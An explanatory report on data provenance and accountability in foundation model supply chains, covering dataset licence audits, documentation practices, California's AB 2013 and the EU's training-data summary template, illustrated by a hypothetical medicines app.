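# Data provenance and accountability in foundation model supply chains

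## The parties behind a foundation model and the three questions about its behaviour

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very large and varied data so that others can adapt it to many uses. Chatbots, coding tools and customer-service systems commonly run on such models. The company whose name appears on the product has often made only part of it, and other organisations may have supplied the data, the model, the computing power or later rounds of training. Researchers call this network an AI supply chain. A company is upstream of another if it is closer to the original data and the first model, and downstream if it is closer to the end user.

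Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made and changed it, and on what terms others may use it. Accountability is a party's duty to explain its part in an outcome and to bear the consequences. Regulators and courts have good reason to ask for provenance records when they want to hold someone accountable for a harmful product. But a full list of what went into a model does not show which parts produced a particular answer, and even when the cause is known, regulators and courts must still decide whose job it was to prevent the harm.

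### Four companies and one wrong answer

A hypothetical app that answers questions about medicines could involve four companies. Company A, the data provider, gathers web pages and health forum posts and sells the collection. Company B, the model provider, uses that collection and many others for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns general patterns from huge quantities of text. This produces a base model, the term for any model that a later developer starts from. Company C licenses the base model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case conversations between pharmacists and customers. Company D builds only the deployment wrapper, which is everything a product adds around a model without retraining it, such as the interface, the filters and the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany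 every user's message).

A user asks the app whether she can take a cold remedy with her paracetamol tablets. The app replies that she can. The remedy also contains paracetamol, and after she takes both for several days, the overdose damages her liver.

Each of the four companies did something that might explain the reply. A's collection includes forum posts in which people recommend the combination. B cleaned the collection with a program that removed most package leaflets because they looked repetitive. C picked conversations in which the pharmacist's answers were short and reassuring. D wrote a system prompt that limits replies to forty words and discourages referrals to a doctor.

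Real chains have more members than this. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also counts infrastructure providers, which supply chips and cloud computing, and intermediaries, which label data, fine-tune models or monitor them for other firms. C would be an intermediary in this scheme. One firm can hold several roles, and material can flow backwards, as when a provider trains its next model on what users typed into the last one.

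The names of the roles also vary between sources. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for firms such as C and D that adapt a model for a specific purpose, while the EU's AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the finished system.

### What went in, what caused it, who answers

The provenance question is what went into the app. To answer it, an investigator would need A's list of websites, B's log of what its cleaning program removed, C's conversations and D's prompt. They would also need the model lineage (the record of which earlier models a model was built from) to confirm that C started from B's model and to identify the version. Good records could show that the bad forum posts were in A's collection and survived B's cleaning, but not that the posts affected the reply. B's model learned from an enormous amount of text, much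 of it describing paracetamol as safe, and might have given the same reply if A had collected none of the bad posts.

The attribution question is whether it would have done so. Attribution means estimating how much a given input caused a behaviour, which depends on the counterfactual of what would have happened without that input. Some counterfactuals are easy to test. Investigators can put the user's question to C's model without D's prompt or, if B cooperates, to the base model without C's fine-tuning. Removing A's posts is much harder because it means repeating the pretraining, so researchers have devised methods that estimate the effect instead.

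Even clean experiments can fail to settle how much each party contributed. Suppose that a proper warning appears when the investigators remove either D's prompt or C's fine-tuning and keep the other. The harmful reply then needed both. Measured by removal, C and D each account for the whole effect, and their shares add up to 200 per cent. An investigator can split the effect equally or by some other rule, but cannot get that rule from the experiment. Reed and colleagues point to the same difficulty in regulation, where a risk can arise from the way several firms' technologies interact and stay hidden until someone uses the finished system.

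Working backwards from the reply alone is no easier. Hopkins and colleagues describe AI systems as non-injective, meaning that two different inputs can produce the same output, so anyone who sees only the output cannot tell which input produced it. Many combinations of data, training and prompt could produce the reply "Yes, you can take both", and its wording does not show which one did.

Even when we know exactly what caused a reply, the accountability question of who must answer for it remains open. Suppose tests show that C's fine-tuning alone was the cause. If C had warned D in writing not to use the model for medical advice and D ignored the warning, most people would blame D. They would blame C if D had asked for safety tests and C had sent false results, even though the cause is the same. D might also have to answer for a reply that its prompt did not help cause, because it sold the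 app and could have tested it first. Liability law sets its own conditions for whether the user could recover money from a supplier further up the chain.

An authority can also hold a party accountable without establishing what caused the harm. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) define accountability as an actor giving an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which judges the account and may impose consequences. A regulator could order D to withdraw the app on the day of the injury, before anyone had traced the reply to its source. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework of the conditions under which AI accountability fails, likewise lists gaps between organisations in a supply chain separately from the inability to trace causes through a system.

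### How far each company can see

Philosophers and lawyers called part of this problem the "many hands" problem before AI supply chains existed. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, when the people involved mostly worked for one organisation that built a program and perhaps bought in some components. Cobbe and colleagues argue that cloud services have changed the problem. Several organisations now produce, deploy and use a system together, each keeps control of its own part while the product is running, and usually none of them controls the whole.

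They call the limit of what a company can see along the chain its accountability horizon. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but may know nothing of the links beyond. D has a contract with C and may know that C built on B's model, but it has probably never heard of A. B knows C as a customer, but may not know that D exists or that anybody is asking its model about medicines.

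The horizon undermines risk assessment, one of the main tools of AI regulation. To judge how likely the app is to give dangerous advice, an assessor has to know how the model was made and how people will use it. B knows the first and D knows the second, and Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no single actor knows enough about both. Faults still pass downstream, as in their example of a face recognition service that performs badly on some demographic groups. Every application that relies on the service inherits the flaw, and the application's developer may learn of it only when something goes wrong. Their analysis is conceptual, and they did not measure how far real companies can see, so the figure of one or two steps is best read as a rule of thumb.

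Contracts can widen the gap. Large providers commonly disclaim responsibility in their terms of service for what happens when customers use their products, and small customers have little power to negotiate. Hopkins and colleagues describe the dispute that can follow, in which the downstream firm blames a change in the upstream model and the upstream firm blames how its customer integrated the model. With few shared records, an outsider has trouble showing that either is wrong.

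### Why engineers pass responsibility along

Limited visibility is only part of the explanation, because people also choose not to look. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about which possible harms they considered their responsibility to address. Most acknowledged that harms could occur, but usually thought that others in the chain should deal with them.

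Widder and Nafus connect this habit with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts. A programmer who uses a module needs to know how to connect to it but can ignore how it works inside. This makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat the people on the other side of the connection as somebody else's concern.

The answers varied with the engineer's place in the chain. One who worked far upstream compared himself to a maker of pipe-making machines whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels, and said, "I didn't make the gun." An engineer in the middle, who assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing parts, said he was not fully responsible for the open-source framework he built on and that final responsibility lay with the client who would deploy the service. Near the end of the chain, a technical lead who built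 virtual reality products for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. He worried about his own supplier, Facebook, whose headsets his company's products ran on. In the medicines example, these three engineers could work for B, C and D respectively, and all three could be sincere.

The interviews show what these engineers believed, not how often harms go unaddressed. The researchers recruited part of their small sample through their own contacts, and they finished the interviews before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made general-purpose models a subject of public debate. Some of the interviews are evidence against the idea that upstream developers can do nothing. One team had removed parts of its toolkit that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in an image, into face recognition, which identifies the person. A determined customer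 could still have built the missing step, but it would have taken extra work. On that evidence, "we cannot control what people do with it" is often an overstatement, because a supplier that cannot prevent a use may still be able to make it harder.

### Putting duties where someone can carry them out

If responsibility shifts between parties along the chain, a regulator can try to assign parts of it. Brown (2023) sets out a way to do this in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI. He asks what information each party can give the others, who has the best incentive to deal with a risk, who is best placed to find and fix it, and what contracts between the parties can and cannot assign.

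The case for matching duties to abilities is practical. When a company uses a model only through an API, it sends queries and receives replies while the model stays on the developer's computers. Only the developer can then alter the model, and it can also watch for prohibited uses, so Brown would give the developer the main duty to find and address risks. If the customer has trained the model further on its own data, more of the duty can pass to the customer, provided that the developer tells it how the original was trained and tested. For the medicines app, this would mean that A documents its sources, B tests the base model and publishes the results, and C tests again after fine-tuning. D would check the app against real questions about medicines and report failures up the supply chain.

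Brown supports the argument with *MacPherson v. Buick*, a 1916 New York judgment that Buick could not sell a car without testing its component parts. Buick could inspect the manufacturing, but the buyer and the dealer could not. The analogy fits AI imperfectly because the assembler of an AI product, unlike Buick, may be unable to test the parts fully. A small firm such as D can try out a model's replies but cannot examine the data behind them.

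Three years later, Reed and colleagues reach a similar position from a different starting point. They would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but would keep primary responsibility with the regulated business that uses the system. If a pharmacy chain offered D's app to its customers, the chain would therefore be primarily responsible, and B, C and D would be answerable for the risks they had shaped.

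Both schemes depend on companies sharing information with each other. Cobbe and colleagues caution that documents describing a single dataset or model are of limited use when the danger lies in the connections between several. A's list of sources and C's test results could each be accurate, and D could read both without learning that short, reassuring answers become dangerous under a forty-word limit. D has to test the combination, because no other company has it. Brown warns that publishing information does not ensure that anyone acts on it. He also recommends saving dated copies of a system, so that investigators can examine the version that was running when the harm occurred. Without such a copy, an update from B could erase the evidence while D's app looked the same.

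### How large the network is

Nobody has a complete list of who supplies whom in AI. The broadest attempt so far is *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026). They began with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches on each for every month since November 2022, using words such as "partnership", "licensing" and "acquisition". Software then collected the pages, and a language model extracted each relationship between two organisations, including its type and direction. More than 13,000 documents yielded a network of about 9,700 organisations. After they removed rarely mentioned names and unclear relationships, 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links remained.

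The extraction appears fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed every detail in 45. They could not check four, mostly because pages had disappeared. In the remaining one, the model had wrongly labelled a completed deal as proposed.

Coverage is the weaker point. Private deals leave no public document, the searches were in English, and the software could not read pages behind paywalls. About 80 per cent of the links, counted month by month, rest on a single document. The map is also densest around the large model providers where the search began. In the medicines example, B would almost certainly be on the map, but A, a small data seller, and C, a small fine-tuning firm, could easily be missing.

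A link on the map is also weaker evidence than a provenance record. According to one entry, OpenAI relied on Scale AI to produce and label training data. According to another, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. Together, they suggest a chain of four companies from data labelling to a finished product. Neither entry names a dataset or model version, so a reader cannot tell whether any of Scale AI's labels went into the model that ByteDance used.

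## The Data Provenance Initiative's audit of training dataset licences

Public datasets are easier to trace than private deals between companies, because their creators usually describe them in a paper or on a web page and often attach a licence. A licence is a copyright holder's permission to use a work on certain conditions, such as crediting the creator or not using the work commercially. A "share-alike" condition requires anyone who adapts the work to release the result on the same terms. Company C in the medicines example would need to know these conditions before it fine-tuned a commercial model on somebody else's data.

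In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of AI researchers and lawyers, audited 1,858 fine-tuning datasets to check how reliable their recorded licences were (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The websites where developers find datasets gave no licence for about 70 per cent of the audited datasets. Where a site did give one, it often differed from the terms the dataset's creators had chosen.

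### How the auditors traced a dataset

The group selected 44 collections that AI developers used widely. A collection bundles datasets into a single download, and the number of datasets varies widely. Alpaca is one dataset of 52,000 exchanges, while xP3x contains 467 datasets in many languages. Five collections supply 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets, so the audit's percentages mostly describe those five. Some datasets appear in more than one collection, and the auditors counted them each time.

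Annotators traced each collection back to the original text. They read about 500 academic papers to find out whether the text came from websites, paid workers or another AI model, and used GPT-4 to point out passages they might have missed.

People reviewed the licences manually, following a procedure that lawyers had helped to design. They gathered every licence reported for a dataset in its paper, in the collection it belonged to, and on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. A licence on the accompanying code did not count, and neither did a Hugging Face label that someone other than the creators had added. If no licence remained, they marked the dataset "unspecified".

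The annotators sorted the remaining licences by whether they allowed commercial use, required credit and included a share-alike condition. When several licences applied to one dataset, they recorded the strictest answer on each point. They assumed that the creators had the right to grant the licence.

### One dataset and its accumulating terms

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, is a typical case. Its creators took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid online workers to write more than 100,000 questions about them. One worker read that precipitation falls under gravity and wrote the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", with the answer "Gravity".

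Wikipedia's contributors wrote the paragraph and share it under a licence that requires credit and has a share-alike condition. SQuAD's creators could set terms for the questions because they are new work, and they chose the same kind of licence. At this stage, a company can use the dataset commercially if it meets both conditions.

Suppose another developer finds the one-word answers too short and has an OpenAI model expand them into explanations. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its output to develop competing models. These terms are a contract with the customer, not a copyright licence, so they may not bind someone else who later downloads the explanations. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this is disputed, but for simplicity they treated the terms as a ban on commercial use. This choice affects their results because about 12 per cent of the datasets they audited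 contained annotations from OpenAI's models.

Finally, suppose a third developer adds the expanded dataset to a large collection and uploads it to Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, a software licence that permits commercial use. Company C would see only that label, but the auditors would record the dataset as non-commercial, with credit and share-alike conditions. The uploader may have acted in good faith, since the auditors found that contributors often mistook a project's code licence for a licence on its data.

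Even with the auditors' entry, C could not be certain of its legal position. Longpre and colleagues say it is unclear whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its data. If it does not, the share-alike condition may not apply to C's model. They also expect the American fair use defence, which permits some unlicensed copying, to be weaker for fine-tuning datasets than for ordinary web text. C would use SQuAD's questions to train a model, which is the purpose SQuAD's creators wrote them for, whereas the Wikipedia paragraph was written to inform readers.

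### What the percentages count

The table sets the licences on each website against those that the auditors found. Every percentage is a share of all 1,858 datasets.

| Source of the licence | No licence given | Same category as the audit | More permissive than the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,339 (72%) | 807 (43%) | 544 (29%) |
| Hugging Face | 1,289 (69%) | 655 (35%) | 505 (27%) |
| Papers with Code | 1,299 (70%) | 1,001 (54%) | 296 (16%) |
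| The audit itself | 570 (31%) | – | – |

The audit's best-known result is that 66 per cent of the Hugging Face licences examined were in a different category from the creator's own. The paper's detailed counts give 1,203 datasets, or 65 per cent, and most of these are omissions. In 894 cases, Hugging Face showed no licence but the auditors found one. In another 175, Hugging Face showed a licence but the auditors could not find one that the creators had given to the data. For the remaining 134, both had a licence but the categories conflicted, and the Hugging Face label was the more permissive in 124 of them.

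The existing labels are still not trustworthy. Hugging Face showed a licence for only 569 datasets, and for 309 of them (54 per cent) the licence category differed from the audit's. The last column of the table also needs careful reading, because it counts a blank label as more permissive than a non-commercial licence. Such blanks make up 217 of the 505 Hugging Face cases.

The share of missing licences fell from roughly 70 per cent to 31 per cent, which suggests that creators had often stated their terms but the websites had not reproduced them. Recovering those terms took expert labour, which a small company might not be able to afford.

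Following the recovered licence terms would also limit what a company could build. Datasets closed to commercial use covered an average of 3.4 task types each, compared with 1.7 for datasets open to commercial use. Of the datasets released in 2023, 61 per cent were closed, up from an average of 20 per cent in earlier years. Much of the increase probably came from text generated by commercial models, which made up 45.5 per cent of the closed datasets and 12.8 per cent of the open ones.

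### Permission from the websites underneath

The creators of a dataset can license only what they own, and the underlying text often belongs to a website or its users. The initiative's next study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), examined about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of web text for pretraining. The sample combined almost 4,000 of the largest domains with 10,000 chosen at random. The initiative used an internet archive to track each site's rules monthly from January 2016 to April 2024.

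Site owners can state their wishes in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists which automated crawlers may visit which pages. Search engines follow robots.txt by custom, but the file has no legal force of its own. In mid-2023, about 1 per cent of the text came from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one of the AI or archive crawlers in the study. By April 2024 the figure was 5 to 7 per cent. Among the largest sites it rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent, with news sites restricting the most.

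Terms of service restricted far more of the text, roughly 45 to 55 per cent, though these estimates are imprecise. The one for RefinedWeb has a margin of error of 30 percentage points.

The two signals often conflicted, and site owners had trouble using robots.txt because they must name each crawler they want to keep out. On the largest sites in C4, owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of the text and Meta's from 4.1 per cent. The researchers think many owners did not know the names of the less famous crawlers. Some 4.5 per cent of sites blocked two names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not block its actual crawler.

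The date of copying also matters. The text in C4 comes from April 2019, so a newspaper that first blocked AI crawlers in 2023 was four years too late to keep its articles out. Recording only the site's current rules would misstate the rules at the time of copying, and recording only the old rules would omit the owner's later objection. The researchers do not treat the earlier absence of a restriction as consent.

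A later audit by the initiative covered speech and video as well as text, across nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. It found that web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube had become the main sources since 2019. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences of their own, yet more than 80 per cent of the source content in widely used datasets came with non-commercial restrictions. Checking only the dataset licences would have missed most of those restrictions.

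### Licences further down the chain

Later researchers have followed licences from datasets into models and applications. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but they still require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets with permissive labels and found that 96.5 per cent lacked the licence text. Only about 28 per cent of models trained on datasets with complete paperwork preserved the notice. About 6 per cent of applications preserved the notice of a model they used.

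*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same group at Queen's University in Canada, looked at how licence terms change along the supply chain. It traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application, and in 62.3 per cent of them at least one item had no licence. One example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model used by 1,656 applications on GitHub. The model is labelled Apache 2.0, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three have share-alike conditions.

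The researchers then examined the 87,639 routes from dataset to application that had a licence at every step. In 15,678 of these, the dataset had share-alike terms, and the application kept them in 739 (4.7 per cent). Where the dataset had permissive terms, the application also had them in 95.1 per cent of routes. The second percentage probably overstates how well developers pass on permissive terms, because they commonly choose permissive licences anyway, so an application's licence can match its dataset's by coincidence.

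Jewitt and colleagues call these changes "license laundering", but a changed label does not prove a breach of the licence. Whether there is a breach depends partly on whether a model is an adaptation of its data, which is unsettled. Lawyers and researchers also disagree about missing licences. Jewitt and colleagues treat a missing licence as leaving all rights with the creator, which is the default in copyright law. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2023 that, depending on the country and how much risk they would accept, developers could often treat such data as open to commercial use because its creators had imposed no conditions. On the stricter view, anyone who relied on Hugging Face's labels could not have used most of the datasets there that Longpre and colleagues audited.

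The findings apply to popular models whose developers say what they trained on. Developers declare training datasets in Hugging Face's metadata for only 7.1 per cent of the models on the site, and nobody knows whether those who don't declare them handle licences better or worse.

Disclosure has also become less common among the models that people download. Members of the initiative and colleagues at Hugging Face analysed 2.2 billion downloads for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect changing demand, since users at first mostly downloaded small models for classifying and searching text and later turned to large generative models. California and the EU now require developers to publish summaries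 of their training data, but these need not list every dataset and its terms. Records of the models themselves can also be incomplete. For example, the company Cursor did not at first disclose the base model it used to build its coding model, Composer 2.

### Documentation formats and how people use them

Researchers had proposed remedies well before the audit. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues listed questions that every dataset's creators should answer about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and who will maintain it. Google researchers later developed data cards, which present similar information in a structured summary. Hugging Face's own template, the dataset card, includes a section on social impact, biases and other limitations.

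These documents are written for human readers, which is a problem for a developer who combines hundreds of datasets. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, puts a dataset's description, licence, files and structure into standard fields that software can read. The Data Provenance Initiative had already built a similar tool, which generates a "data provenance card" listing the sources, creators and licences of every dataset in a chosen mixture. A developer who merges two mixtures can join their cards.

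Most creators have filled in the templates poorly. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and found that only 30.9 per cent had a card with any content, though those datasets received 95 per cent of all downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had text in every recommended section, but the section on biases and limitations made up just 2.1 per cent of the cards' text.

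That study used software to detect whether a section had content, which is weak evidence of quality. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a manual review of 321 dataset cards, only 18 per cent of which documented who had produced the source data. An investigator would need that information to trace company C's conversations back to the people who wrote them.

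The design of the hosting website makes a large difference to how well datasets are documented. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, applied a checklist to 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four sites. Every dataset on OpenML and the UCI repository had licence information, compared with 68 per cent on Kaggle and 48 per cent on Hugging Face. The researchers noticed that creators tended to supply information when the site had a dedicated field for it. Only 2 per cent of the datasets had a warning about unsuitable uses, and none had an explanation of what would happen to older versions.

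This supports using standard fields, though they can still contain errors. Hugging Face generates Croissant files from information already on the site, so any mistake in a licence label there carries over to the file, where other software can copy it automatically.

### Licences and what a model learns

Suppose company C has perfect licence records, showing who wrote and edited each pharmacist's reply and on what terms C may use it. Fine-tuning on those replies would still produce a model that gives short, reassuring answers. Negotiating a new licence for the same text would not change the model, but changing the answers about paracetamol might, even under the same licence. Similarly, the worker who wrote "Gravity" for SQuAD could have written "wind" without changing the dataset's terms.

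Training also breaks the link between a document and its effects on the model. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), explains that a language model stores what it learns as numerical parameters, which do not by default point back to their sources.

Provenance records can still narrow the search for a cause. Hohensinner and colleagues suggest that developers could use them to link a detected bias to particular parts of the training data, and mark those parts before the next round of training. If C knew which pharmacy each conversation came from, it could fine-tune the model again without one pharmacy's conversations and compare the answers.

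## California's and the EU's requirements to publish training data summaries

Dataset cards and datasheets are voluntary, so their creators decide how much to put in them. California and the EU, however, require developers to publish a summary of their training data. California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to generative AI. The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. Neither law requires a list of individual works.

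### Whom AB 2013 covers

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the statute, which defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system for public use. Developers must post a summary of their training data on their own website before each new release or substantial modification of a generative system. The requirement covers systems released since 1 January 2022 that Californians can use, whether or not they pay. Fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body.

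In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises companies that materially modify other firms' models to check whether the law covers them. In the medicines example, it probably would cover company C, because C's fine-tuning changed the model's answers. It is less clear what data C would have to describe. The duty concerns data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests only C's pharmacist conversations. But the summary must cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include everything company B used for pretraining, and C cannot find out what most of that was. None of the twelve categories requires C to name B's model.

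### OpenAI's answers to the twelve categories

The table compares the categories with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, a web page of fewer than 300 words.

| What AB 2013 requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and staff, and synthetic data; no names |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help the systems "better understand human language and the world" |
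| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | "Trillions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data | Some "may be protected by copyright"; some is in the public domain |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Partners provide access to some data; no terms |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Some data "may include" it |
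| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers) | Some data "may include" it |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Steps to reduce personal information; unnamed techniques to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the data was collected | From about 2018, and continuing |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | 2021 |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes |

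A token is a short piece of data, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes as one unit. Synthetic data is data generated by software, often another AI model.

OpenAI touched on nearly every category, but it answered three of the "whether" questions with "may". Its page also covers all its systems together, so readers cannot tell which data went into which model. It is hard to judge whether this is enough. The lawyer Warrington Parker notes that the law does not define "high-level", its term for the level of detail, or provide a compliance mechanism (Parker, in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*). Goodwin expects other developers to base their summaries on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these early pages may set the standard in practice.

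### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Open-source models are not exempt. Providers must complete the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training from pretraining to fine-tuning. The form excludes material supplied to a model only when it answers a question, so company D's system prompt would not appear.

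The EU requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office will not check whether a provider used a particular work.

The EU is clearer than California about modified models. In the EU, a company that changes a model enough to become its provider needs to describe only the data it added. Separate guidelines set the threshold for becoming a provider. The company must also name the original model and link to that model's summary, if one exists, which lets readers trace the model's lineage.

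The amount of detail depends on the data's source. The last column below comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the company dated 2 September, the day before it put the model on the EU market.

| Source of data | What the template requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for "large" datasets; a description of the rest | Text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
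| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Yes or no, and the type of content | Neither: OpenAI added a third box, "Other" |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known; otherwise a description | Yes; "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Web pages the provider crawled | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of website but no domains |
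| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it; information about others | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4; unnamed internal and third-party models |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of its type that the provider used. A provider that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, for example, could leave a dataset of 200 billion tokens unnamed. Small companies need to list only the top 5 per cent of crawled domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that developers were unsure from the start whether to apply the domain rule's 10 per cent threshold to each type of content separately or to all of it together.

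The rules require the least disclosure about commercial suppliers because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. If A privately sold its collection of forum posts to B, B would only have to describe the collection in general terms and could leave A's name out of the summary.

### What three readers could learn

Suppose a journalist wants to know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on the articles on her website. OpenAI's California page gives her nothing to check. With the EU summary, she can search Common Crawl for her site and look for GPTBot in her server's visitor logs. But Common Crawl regularly publishes new editions, and OpenAI did not specify any, so she does not know which to search. Even if she finds both her site and GPTBot, she cannot tell whether OpenAI filtered out her articles. A partner or data broker might also have supplied her work, even if she finds neither.

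A copyright holder could ask OpenAI directly whether her work is in its training data. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they crawled a particular domain, but they don't have to. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California's lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data (Wu 2025, *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*).

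An auditor could check the summaries for inconsistencies. OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates the crawled data from March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. The earlier date may refer to pages that someone else had collected, but OpenAI does not explain it. OpenAI also said that it did not train on users' interactions with the model but did train on their interactions with its other products and services, which it said included ChatGPT. The auditor could ask about both points but could not calculate how much of the training data came from any one source, because the template does not require the proportions.

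One of the Commission's aims is to help downstream developers judge how diverse a model's data is. Company C would learn that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, and that three named OpenAI models generated some of its training data. If C knew of a fault in GPT-5.6, it could test the newer model for it. OpenAI reports strong English coverage and "substantial representation across EU official languages" but gives no figure for any language, so a pharmacy chain in Latvia could not tell how much Latvian the training data contained. C also could not find out whether "quality filtering" had removed package leaflets.

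### How other developers' summaries compare

AIAL, a research group on AI accountability in Dublin, grades the EU summaries for transparency and for usefulness to the people who might rely on them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published in August, reports average grades of around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. The researchers had trouble finding some summaries, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

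A later count, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The highest grades went to developers of open models, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Their summaries show that a provider can complete the template well, although developers who already publish their data have fewer secrets to protect.

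Some of the vagueness comes from the template. Providers report the amount of text in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, compared eleven entries and found Google's Gemini 3 Pro in the same band as SmolLM3-3B, a small open model. The questions about sources were more informative. Meta, OpenAI and xAI reported using all six kinds of data in the table above, while the image company Bria reported only licensed data. Google had answered only three of the six questions.

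The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about training data and other topics, with one point for each indicator they satisfy. Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the December 2025 edition found the make-up of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how companies acquire the data and its characteristics. That edition came out just before AB 2013 took effect and eight months before the AI Office could impose fines, so it is better evidence of what companies disclosed without enforcement than of the laws' effects.

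### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to stop him enforcing AB 2013. Its claims rest on three amendments to the US Constitution, which AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists as the First (compelled speech), the Fifth (taking of property) and the Fourteenth (vagueness).

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. xAI argues that its datasets, and the ways it uses them, are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", so publishing them would destroy the property (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). The company also told the court that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models (Law360, *XAI Seeks To Block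 Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

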